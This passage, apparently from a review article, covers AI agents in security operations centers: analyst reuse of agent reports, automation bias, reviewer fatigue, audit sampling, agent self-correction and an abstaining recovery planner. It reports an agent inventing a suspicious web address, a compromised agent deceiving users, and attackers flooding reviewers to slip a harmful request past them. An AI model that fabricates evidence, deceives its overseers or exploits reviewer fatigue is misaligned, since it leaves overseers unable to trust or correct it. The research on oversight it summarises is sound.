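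For the last four months, the students offered the Companion to other experienced analysts. Six analysts used it on the 108 tickets in the study, though three of them handled 100 of the tickets. On 98 tickets (91%), the analyst's final report reused some or all of the Companion's text.

The analysts were more selective about the agent's judgements. They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action but usually kept most of the investigation. So analysts can find an agent's evidence useful even when they disagree with its conclusion.

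Many of the disagreements arose because analysts had local knowledge that the Companion's tools could not provide. The Companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single rule, which flags connections to a service that can make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a connection might be alarming at a bank, but it is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices.

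In seven cases, the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the Companion, which reported a malware sample as being on the computer when the alert's background notes had cited it only as an example. They thought the other six could reasonably have been judged either way. On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

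### Why reuse is not accuracy

The 91% reuse rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a draft the analyst accepts gets the same score whether it is right or wrong. The published counts imply that the analysts closed as harmless all 38 alerts that the Companion had called harmless. If one of them was a real attack, the Companion and the analyst both missed it, and the ticket counts as an agreement. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts had seen the Companion's reasoning and were therefore not independent judges of its accuracy.

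Reuse can also rise when accuracy has not changed. During the study, the researchers wrote a second set of standard instructions for the Companion that changed only the layout of its reports, not the steps of its investigations. Median reuse was 70% under the original instructions and 94% under the new ones. Different analysts and tickets may explain part of this gap, but some of it probably reflects how well the report suited its reader.

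Another change made the Companion's work easier to check. In the first four weeks, analysts used it on only three tickets, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The model could produce only text, so it could not have invented the images. By the last four weeks, analysts were using the Companion on about 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots let an analyst confirm a finding without repeating the search, but they don't show what the Companion failed to look up.

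### How much time did the Companion save?

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time on each ticket. They timed the assisted work but relied on the analysts' estimates of how long the same work took by hand. One analyst had a median time of 9.9 minutes with the Companion and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes without it, so that analyst's saving could be anything from almost nothing to about half.

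Another analyst's median time with the Companion was 20.6 minutes. This analyst had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket by hand and 20 to 30 for a complex one. If the tickets were mostly routine, the Companion may have slowed the work down. But the measured times include interruptions, so the true savings could be larger than these comparisons suggest.

The analysts also chose which tickets to use the Companion on, and they may have picked the kinds it handled well. If so, it would save less time on the rest. Even if it cut the time spent on each ticket by 40%, using it on 48% of tickets would cut the total time by only about 19%, assuming those tickets normally take as long as the others.

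Another SOC might not get the same result. The researchers built the Companion for this SOC and were available to improve it, and the managers gave access only to experienced analysts. The analysts also knew that the tool was experimental and that they were responsible for any mistake. They might check it less carefully if their employer officially approved it.

An analyst said the Companion reduced the time spent on "boring procedural tasks" and left more for analysis. If analysts use the saved time to investigate more deeply, their decisions may improve while the time per ticket hardly changes, and the time figures would miss this benefit. Measuring it would again require knowing which decisions were right.

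### Controlled comparisons

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries the model wrote by itself often omitted critical details or contained factual errors, but analysts working with the model could write more readable and consistent summaries with less effort.

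Summaries suit collaboration because an analyst who handled an incident can notice what a draft leaves out, and correcting a draft is often quicker than writing one. When analysts review an agent's investigation of a new alert, they have no memory of the event to compare it with. The result therefore supports using models for reports more than for triage.

Microsoft has run randomised trials of Security Copilot, an assistant it sells to security teams. In one trial, published in 2024, it randomly assigned experienced professionals to do a set of security tasks with or without Copilot. Those with Copilot were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. Random assignment makes it less likely that one group was simply better at the job. But Microsoft designed the tasks and profits if the product looks useful, and prepared tasks may suit an assistant better than an ordinary shift does. Ndichu and colleagues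 class Microsoft's trial evidence as "vendor or preprint", separately from peer-reviewed field trials.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, a study of live work by three Microsoft researchers (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), found that adopting Copilot, the company's generative AI tool, was associated with a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident. The researchers caution that other differences between organisations could explain this. For example, a company that buys Copilot may also be hiring analysts or replacing old software. Faster resolution also doesn't help if the analyst closes a real attack as harmless.

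Both Microsoft studies compare work with AI against work without it. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) makes the same comparison for people using a language model to detect phishing emails and network intrusions. These results show whether the model helps the person, but a SOC considering an autonomous agent also needs to know whether adding a person improves on what the agent does alone.

### Better than the analyst, or better than both?

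Suppose an analyst working alone judges 80 out of 100 alerts correctly, an agent working alone judges 90 correctly, and the analyst with the agent's advice judges 85 correctly. A trial comparing the analyst with and without the agent would show an improvement of five alerts. But the SOC would have made five fewer mistakes by leaving the decisions to the agent.

This can happen if the analyst corrects six of the agent's ten mistakes but also overturns 11 of its 90 correct answers, which leaves the pair with 90 + 6 − 11 = 85 correct answers. If the analyst overturned only two correct answers, the pair would get 94 right and do better than either alone. A reviewer makes an agent more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

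*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combinations lost accuracy when the task was to make a decision and did relatively better when it was to create content.

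That pattern fits the evidence from SOCs. Practitioners are wary of using models for triage, which is a decision task, but both they and Kramer's results support using models to help write reports, which is content creation. The meta-analysis also found that combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. So if agents become better than analysts at handling a certain kind of alert, having an analyst review every answer could make the results worse.

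There are two reasons not to apply the average directly to a SOC. Most of the experiments used systems older than today's agents, and their participants did other work. The average also compares the pair with whichever of the human or the AI turned out to do better alone, which a SOC can know only if it has measured both. In the example, a SOC that didn't know whether the analyst or the agent was better and picked one at random would get 85 alerts right on average, the same as the pair.

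Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose one of the analyst's six corrections catches an attack the agent had dismissed, the other five release accounts the agent had locked by mistake, and all 11 spoiled answers are harmless accounts that the analyst locks. At the earlier costs of $50,000 per missed attack and $500 per mistaken lock, the corrections save $52,500 and the spoiled answers cost $5,500. Reviewing all 100 alerts at $25 each costs another $2,500. The pair is less accurate than the agent alone, but it saves the SOC a net $44,500.

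The result reverses if the analyst dismisses the agent's warning about one real attack and catches none that the agent missed. Comparisons of analysts, agents and pairs therefore have to count missed attacks and false alarms separately. The Microsoft trial's 7% gain in accuracy alone doesn't show whether missed attacks or false alarms became less common.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an analyst alone, an agent alone and the two together on the same live alerts with known outcomes. The university penetration test described earlier compared professionals with agents on one network, but did not compare either with a professional and an agent working together. The South Florida researchers observed analysts and an agent working together on live alerts, but did not test either alone or establish which verdicts were right.

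A SOC could run such a test by having each alert investigated three times. One analyst would work without the agent, another would work with it, and the agent would work alone, with no power to act on its verdict. The analysts would need to swap roles regularly so that one very good analyst did not make either arrangement look better. They would also have to record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

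Establishing the right answers is the hardest part. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, as in the SOC cited earlier, 100,000 alerts would contain only about ten. If one arrangement caught nine of them and another caught seven, the difference could easily be due to chance. The SOC could add harmless copies of attacks, but it would have to spread them out, because analysts who see attacks every hour may pay more attention than they normally would.

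Specialists who had not seen the verdicts would then need to reinvestigate the real alerts on which the three disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed. Checking only the disagreements would not reveal any attack that all three had missed. Banstola and colleagues suggest a similar check for the Companion, in which independent analysts redo some of its tickets.

A test with 1,000 alerts, 100 of them staged attacks, would require 2,000 investigations by analysts. At $25 each, these would cost $50,000, the same amount assumed earlier for one missed attack. The specialists' work would cost extra. The SOC should report the results separately for each kind of alert, because an analyst might greatly improve the agent's decisions about unusual student devices but add nothing when a laptop runs known malware.

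## Do human supervisors catch an agent's mistakes?

An analyst needs only one click to approve an agent's request to lock the Lisbon and Singapore account. Checking the request takes longer because the analyst has to look at the evidence behind it. The SOC's records look the same whether or not the analyst checked, so they can't show how many wrong requests the analysts would have refused.

Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain the information an analyst needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent problems and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code hidden in that script to run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside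 it. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder and, an hour later, ask to share the folder with a contractor. Each request looks harmless by itself, but approving both would expose the list to the contractor.

### Why supervisors stop looking

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a problem with human supervision in industrial plants. Companies automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is controlling it properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

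An analyst on the loop, who watches a list of an agent's account locks, is in much the same position. An analyst in the loop at least has to answer each request, but if 999 out of 1,000 are right, the analyst has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automated aids and concluded that complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the machine for their attention. Analysts who supervise an agent will often be in this position because they have investigations of their own.

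Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has led people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a machine did not flag. In a security operations center, an analyst might approve locking an innocent employee's account, or ignore a real attack because the agent closed the alert.

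### How often do people accept wrong output?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

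An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943. However, Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the automated check. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake.

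In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an agent. In two of the six, the agent wrote code with a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of the 43 they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects that made the tests fail. An agent that wrongly closes an alert produces no failed test, so its mistake resembles the defects that were harder to catch.

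Two other experiments gave people wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used questions on which a model had low confidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on easy identification tasks.

| Study | People and task | Wrong output accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers, one dangerous command each | 86% |
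| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers, hidden defects in code | 61% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Participants, questions a model was unsure about | 61% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | General public, easy identification tasks | 18% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | West Point cadets, same tasks | 8% |

The participants who accepted 61% of the model's wrong suggestions accepted 77% of its right ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

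Specialists doing familiar work seem to be better at catching mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies without automation bias, all of which had experts do tasks that matched their real work. Five of the studies that did find it recruited online workers with no stake in the answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases caught most of an assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its incorrect advice.

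*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Correct advice led the experts to fix a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments, so on this measure they would have done slightly better without the AI.

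People can also rely on a machine too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The AI led them to abandon a correct answer 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from its help. When several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, however, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. A SOC that shows analysts matching verdicts from several agents may therefore make errors harder to catch, especially if the agents share a model and its mistakes.

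None of these experiments measured how often SOC analysts catch an agent's wrong verdicts. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a test with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left running it for future work. Deliberate deception may be harder to notice than accidental errors. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 2.7% of 303 participants recognised that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### What users of deployed agents do

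Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its individual permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests they consider plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

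Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and intervening.

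The interruptions suggest that experienced users still pay attention, but not that they catch most mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Nearly all the interruption data also come from software development, where a user can often undo a bad edit before it reaches a live system.

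*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. Even if analysts have approved a type of action many times, a SOC would need to investigate some of those actions again to know whether the agent should be allowed to act alone.

### The 500-hour review queue

If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and an analyst spends three minutes reviewing each, a day's reviews take 500 hours, or more than 62 eight-hour shifts. That number of decisions is realistic, since Tsegai and colleagues write that analysts at large organisations process tens of thousands of alerts per day. Three minutes may be too short for a complicated case.

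A SOC with six analysts on an eight-hour shift has 48 analyst-hours a day. If they review all of an agent's roughly 10,000 daily decisions, each gets about 17 seconds, which is enough to read a summary and click. If they spend three minutes on each, they can review 960, and more than 9,000 go unread. The SOC has to approve decisions superficially, review only some of them, or hire many more analysts.

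Selective review can catch more mistakes than reviewing everything if people become less careful as their workload grows. Suppose 1,000 requests include ten harmful ones. An analyst who reads all 1,000 and catches 20% of the harmful ones stops two. If the SOC picks out 100 risky requests that include seven of the ten, an analyst who catches 60% of those seven stops about four. The three harmful requests that weren't picked out go ahead without review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. The reviewer is simulated, so the best number of requests to send a real team remains unknown.

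Users don't necessarily review approval requests more closely when they get fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had users write rules for which actions an agent could take alone, which needed approval and which were forbidden. The rules reduced the number of approval requests for actions beyond the agent's task, but users approved a larger share of the ones they saw. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out.

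Attackers can exploit fatigue too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. An intruder could trigger hundreds of harmless alerts before starting the real attack, so that the important request reaches a tired analyst. A SOC could monitor the number of requests and bring in another analyst when it rises suddenly.

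### What can an audit find?

If nobody reviews most of an agent's decisions beforehand, auditors can check a sample afterwards. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest that reviewing completed investigations is especially important in the first 90 to 180 days. But if one closed alert in 1,000 hides an attack, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including such an alert (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, auditors would need to check about 3,000 alerts, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each.

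The auditors also have to recognise an attack when they see it. If they recognise half, they have only about a 14% chance of finding one in a sample of 300, so finding none is weak reassurance. Even if they recognise every attack, a clean sample of 300 shows with 95% confidence only that no more than about one closed alert in 100 hides an attack. Among 10,000 closed alerts, that could still mean almost 100 missed attacks.

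Risk-weighted sampling makes audits more likely to include a missed attack by checking riskier alerts more often. Suppose 10,000 closed alerts include ten missed attacks, six of them in a group of 1,000 that the SOC considers risky. This group might include alerts about administrators' accounts and investigations in which the agent's searches returned nothing. If all 300 audits come from this group, the chance of including at least one missed attack rises from 26% to about 88%, but nobody checks the other 9,000 alerts, which include four missed attacks. With 240 audits from the risky group and 60 from the rest, the chance is still about 81%.

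The SOC then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates how many attacks the agent missed. Auditors checked 240 of the 1,000 alerts in the risky group, so each attack found there counts as about four. Each attack found among the rest counts as 150, so a single find can change the estimate substantially. The method also depends on knowing where mistakes are likely. If the SOC uses the agent's own confidence to define risk, the agent's confident mistakes will end up in the group that auditors rarely check.

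The planted test cases suggested earlier for counting an agent's misses can also test its reviewers. The SOC can add staged attacks that look as if the agent closed them, or requests to lock innocent accounts, and count how many the reviewers catch. Approving a planted request must not affect a live system, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text of the request changed.

A few planted cases give only a rough measure of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 14 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, and reviewers may learn to recognise the tests.

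Planted cases may not keep reviewers alert for long either. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that a monthly test can measure attention without doing much to maintain it. Bainbridge also warned against artificially increasing a machine's failures to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the machine. A SOC can reduce this risk by telling reviewers, soon after they answer, which cases it planted.

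### What helps reviewers catch mistakes?

Reviewers need evidence they can verify quickly, such as the screenshots the Companion attached in the university SOC, rather than a fluent paragraph they have to take on trust. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the machine's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's written analysis to AI predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change over-reliance.

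*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a tool that suggests relevant context to people checking intrusion alerts. Non-experts using it classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. These results support giving reviewers relevant context, but they don't measure how often participants noticed when the tool pointed them to the wrong information.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the agent's answer. The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance in settings other than SOC alert triage. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since AI advice changed the pathology experts' minds even after they had given their own estimates. It also requires analysts to do much of the investigation that the agent was supposed to save them. A SOC could require this step for an audit sample and for the most harmful actions, and let analysts see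 the agent's answer first in routine cases.

More review time seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that longer reviews find more defects. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger.

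The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. A SOC that asks for a written justification only when an analyst refuses a request may therefore discourage refusals. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse requests, or they can't stop the mistakes they find. None of these experiments tested how much formal authority changes what reviewers do.

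Supervisors' catch rates need to be measured because their confidence is a poor guide to how many mistakes they catch. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the study. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence barely changed. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice, and the two effects can't be separated because every participant received the feedback.

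### Who can supervise if juniors no longer triage?

In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this also holds in a SOC, a good supervisor needs to know how to investigate an alert, which many analysts learn in Tier 1 triage.

Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on what worked. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A SOC that hands triage to an agent today still has analysts who did it for years, so it may not notice the loss of skill until they leave.

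Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the same argument about AI agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research from several fields in which people who relied on automation lost skills or became less vigilant, and recommend rotating supervisors and maintaining their skills. Their position paper has no measurements of SOC analysts before and after an agent took over their triage, so it is unknown how quickly analysts would lose their skills or how many juniors would fail to develop them.

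Supporters of automation reply that analysts move to harder work. Bugal said autonomous functions close more than half the cases in Sophos's monitoring service, and AI has freed investigators to develop new ways of detecting attacks. Sophos sells the service, but the claim is plausible for people who already know how to investigate.

The argument that analysts can move to harder work is less convincing for someone in their first job. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, classified 29 SOC functions and found that most require slow, deliberate thinking or a mixture of slow and fast. There is therefore plenty of harder work, but junior analysts still need a way to learn it. Yaich and colleagues also propose making the supervision of agents a separate SOC function, which would give experienced analysts time to supervise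 but would not train their successors.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If a junior analyst spent one hour of every eight-hour shift triaging alerts without the agent, at ten minutes per alert, they would triage six alerts a shift, or about 1,300 a year. If the agent investigated the same alerts separately, the SOC could also audit it by comparing its verdicts with the analyst's, which the agent can't have influenced.

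These alerts would include very few real attacks, so juniors would also need staged ones. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. A junior analyst would therefore practise testing competing explanations of an alert, because a checklist of known attacks won't help with a new one.

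## How can an agent detect and correct its own errors?

Human supervisors miss many of an agent's mistakes, so it would help if the agent caught some of them first. It can reread its answer or look for new evidence. Suppose the agent assumed that the employee doesn't use a VPN, and so decided that a thief made the Singapore login. If it only rereads its reasoning, it may keep that verdict because it follows from the assumption. If it searches the VPN records and finds a connection at 9:48, it has a reason to change its verdict.

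### Rereading without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. They had GPT-4 answer 200 school maths problems, review each answer for mistakes, and then answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. In another test, they used the correct answers to stop the model from revising anything it had got right, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could repair some wrong answers, but it couldn't reliably tell which answers were wrong. A SOC agent doesn't have that help, because nobody knows the correct verdicts in advance.

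Huang and colleagues also had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, this debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Voting was the better use of the same number of responses in this test, though it doesn't remove errors that all the copies share.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length and often re-examine a provisional answer before giving a final one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) analysed how eight such models solved maths problems. More than 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The low correction rate is partly unavoidable, since a model can't correct an answer that is already right. But the text written after the first answer made up 17% to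 48% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also re-examined their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Analysts shouldn't treat a long stretch of checking in an agent's log as strong evidence that its verdict is right.

More recent results are better for some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions must meet several conditions at once. These puzzles can be hard to solve, but a model can easily check a solution by going through the conditions one by one. Rereading their answers removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so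 its accuracy fell slightly. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained little on most tasks, perhaps because it had already corrected itself while reasoning.

Deciding whether a thief made the Singapore login is more like the reasoning questions than the logic puzzles, because no list of conditions settles it. Rereading can still help the agent check its report against explicit requirements, such as covering both logins and giving the right times.

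Self-correction is difficult partly because models tend not to correct their own statements. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own answer or in a user's message. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 of them in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

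To help an agent catch its own errors, a security operations center could try opening a new session and presenting the agent's verdict as another analyst's claim, but the benefit may be small. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. A new session with the same logs would also lack any evidence the agent had failed to collect.

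### Can the model use new evidence?

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) found that one correction method, Reflexion, lowered models' scores without external tools and raised them with tools on questions that require facts from several documents. Models averaged 80.8% without any correction, 69.5% with Reflexion alone, and 88.0% with Reflexion and tools. The test used only about 100 of these questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

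An agent also has to be able to fix an error once it has evidence of it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3 14B succeeded in 43% and the smallest model in 17%. A SOC that runs a small model on its own computers to protect confidential logs can't assume that the model will fix its errors, even when told exactly what they are.

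Security evidence is also much less exact than a word count. If a program finds that a text is 12 words too long, the model can fix it by cutting 12 words. A VPN connection at 9:48 makes an innocent explanation more likely, but a thief could be using the VPN too.

### A planner that can decline to act

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, combine self-checking with outside evidence. Their method plans the recovery from an attack, so it starts after someone has established that the attack is real. Suppose a thief has used the stolen account to reach a file server. The method then works as follows:

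1. The model reads a description of the system, the logs and the list of actions taken so far. It proposes several possible next actions, such as isolating the server, blocking the thief's address or resetting the password.
2. For each proposal, the model predicts how many more steps the recovery would take.
3. The software calculates a consistency score from these predictions. The closer they are to one another, the higher the score.
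4. If the score is above a threshold, the software selects the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it doesn't act and seeks more evidence or a person's judgement.
5. After abstaining, it obtains feedback on the action it would have selected. The feedback can come from an expert or from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the system on which the software can try the action safely.
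6. The software adds the feedback to the model's prompt, and the model proposes new actions.

The aim is to avoid hallucinated actions, which Hammar and colleagues define more narrowly than false or unsupported output. An action aₜ counts as hallucinated if

E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁]

Here T is the time remaining until the task is complete, E is the expected value, and the definition assumes that all later actions are optimal. An action is hallucinated if it doesn't bring the end of the recovery any closer, as when an agent patches a vulnerability that doesn't exist or shuts down a server that the attack never touched.

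Under this definition, an action based on a false explanation is not hallucinated if it happens to speed up the recovery. The definition also measures only recovery time, so isolating a production server could cost a company $100,000 and still not count as hallucinated if it shortened the recovery by one step.

Nobody knows the true remaining time in advance, so the method uses disagreement between predictions as a warning sign. For N proposed actions with predicted times Tᵢ and an average prediction T̄, the consistency score is

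λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

The constant β sets how quickly the score falls as the predictions spread out. Hammar and colleagues used three proposals, a β of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 steps, their squared differences from the average of 5.33 add up to 0.67. The score is exp(−0.3 × 0.67), or about 0.82, which is below the threshold, so the software abstains. If all three predictions are 5, the score is 1 and the software selects an action.

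These settings are so strict that, if the predictions are whole numbers, the software can act only when all three are identical, and it then chooses among the tied actions at random. In one of the paper's worked examples, predictions of 10, 12 and 11 steps represent a model predicting that all three actions would be effective. They score 0.55, so the software would abstain in that case too. Predictions of 50, 50 and 51 score the same as 5, 5 and 6, although a difference of one step matters less in a long recovery.

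The score also compares only the predicted times, not the actions. If one proposal isolated the file server and another kept it online to watch the thief, but the model predicted five more steps for both, they would be scored as perfectly consistent. Hammar and colleagues let a SOC add its own constraints, such as a rule that customers must keep access to a service.

### How to choose the threshold

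A higher threshold lets fewer bad actions through but causes more abstentions. To set it, the SOC collects cases where the software would have chosen an action known to be hallucinated. It calculates the consistency score for each case and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and a limit of κ on the share of bad actions that may get through, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up.

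With 100 bad cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, because 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96. If the next bad case comes from the same source as the first 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/101, or just under 5%.

The rule needs at least 19 bad cases to guarantee a 5% limit and at least 99 to guarantee a 1% limit. With fewer, no threshold can guarantee the limit, so the software always abstains. It would also always abstain if five or more of the 100 bad cases had a perfect score of 1, because the threshold would then be 1 and no score could exceed it.

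The 5% limit means that when the model's preferred action is bad, the software executes it at most 5% of the time. The share of executed actions that are bad can exceed 5%, because it also depends on how often the model chooses badly and how many good choices pass the threshold. The table shows three invented cases of 1,000 choices each, in which exactly 5% of the bad choices pass the threshold.

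| Bad choices | Good choices | Bad actions executed | Good actions executed | Share of executed actions that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 10 | 400 (half pass) | 2% |
| 200 | 800 | 10 | 40 (one in 20 passes) | 20% |
| 900 | 100 | 45 | 50 (half pass) | 47% |

The guarantee is the same in all three cases, but in the last one almost half of the actions the agent executes are wrong. A SOC that wants to limit the share of executed actions that are wrong has to measure that share directly.

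The limit also applies to a single attempt, whereas the method keeps trying until a set of proposals passes. If the model's choices stayed bad for ten attempts and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Feedback should lower this figure by improving later choices, but it also changes the prompt, so later proposals may no longer resemble the cases used to set the threshold. Hammar and colleagues suggest that a person can stop the process if it doesn't settle within about two to ten attempts.

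Some errors are consistent. If a misleading log entry causes the model to attribute the theft to a vulnerability the server doesn't have, all three proposals may include a patch for it and their predictions may match. The calibration allows for such errors only at the rate they occurred in the bad cases, and an attacker who learns how to cause them can make them far more common. Attackers also change their methods for other reasons, and a threshold based on last year's attacks offers no guarantee against new ones. The SOC would have to collect new bad cases regularly, and it would learn about some of them only after they had done harm.

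### What the tests found

Hammar and colleagues tested the method on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. In one, ransomware had infected a Windows XP server, and the ideal response took six actions:

1. Disconnect the server.
2. Look for other infected machines.
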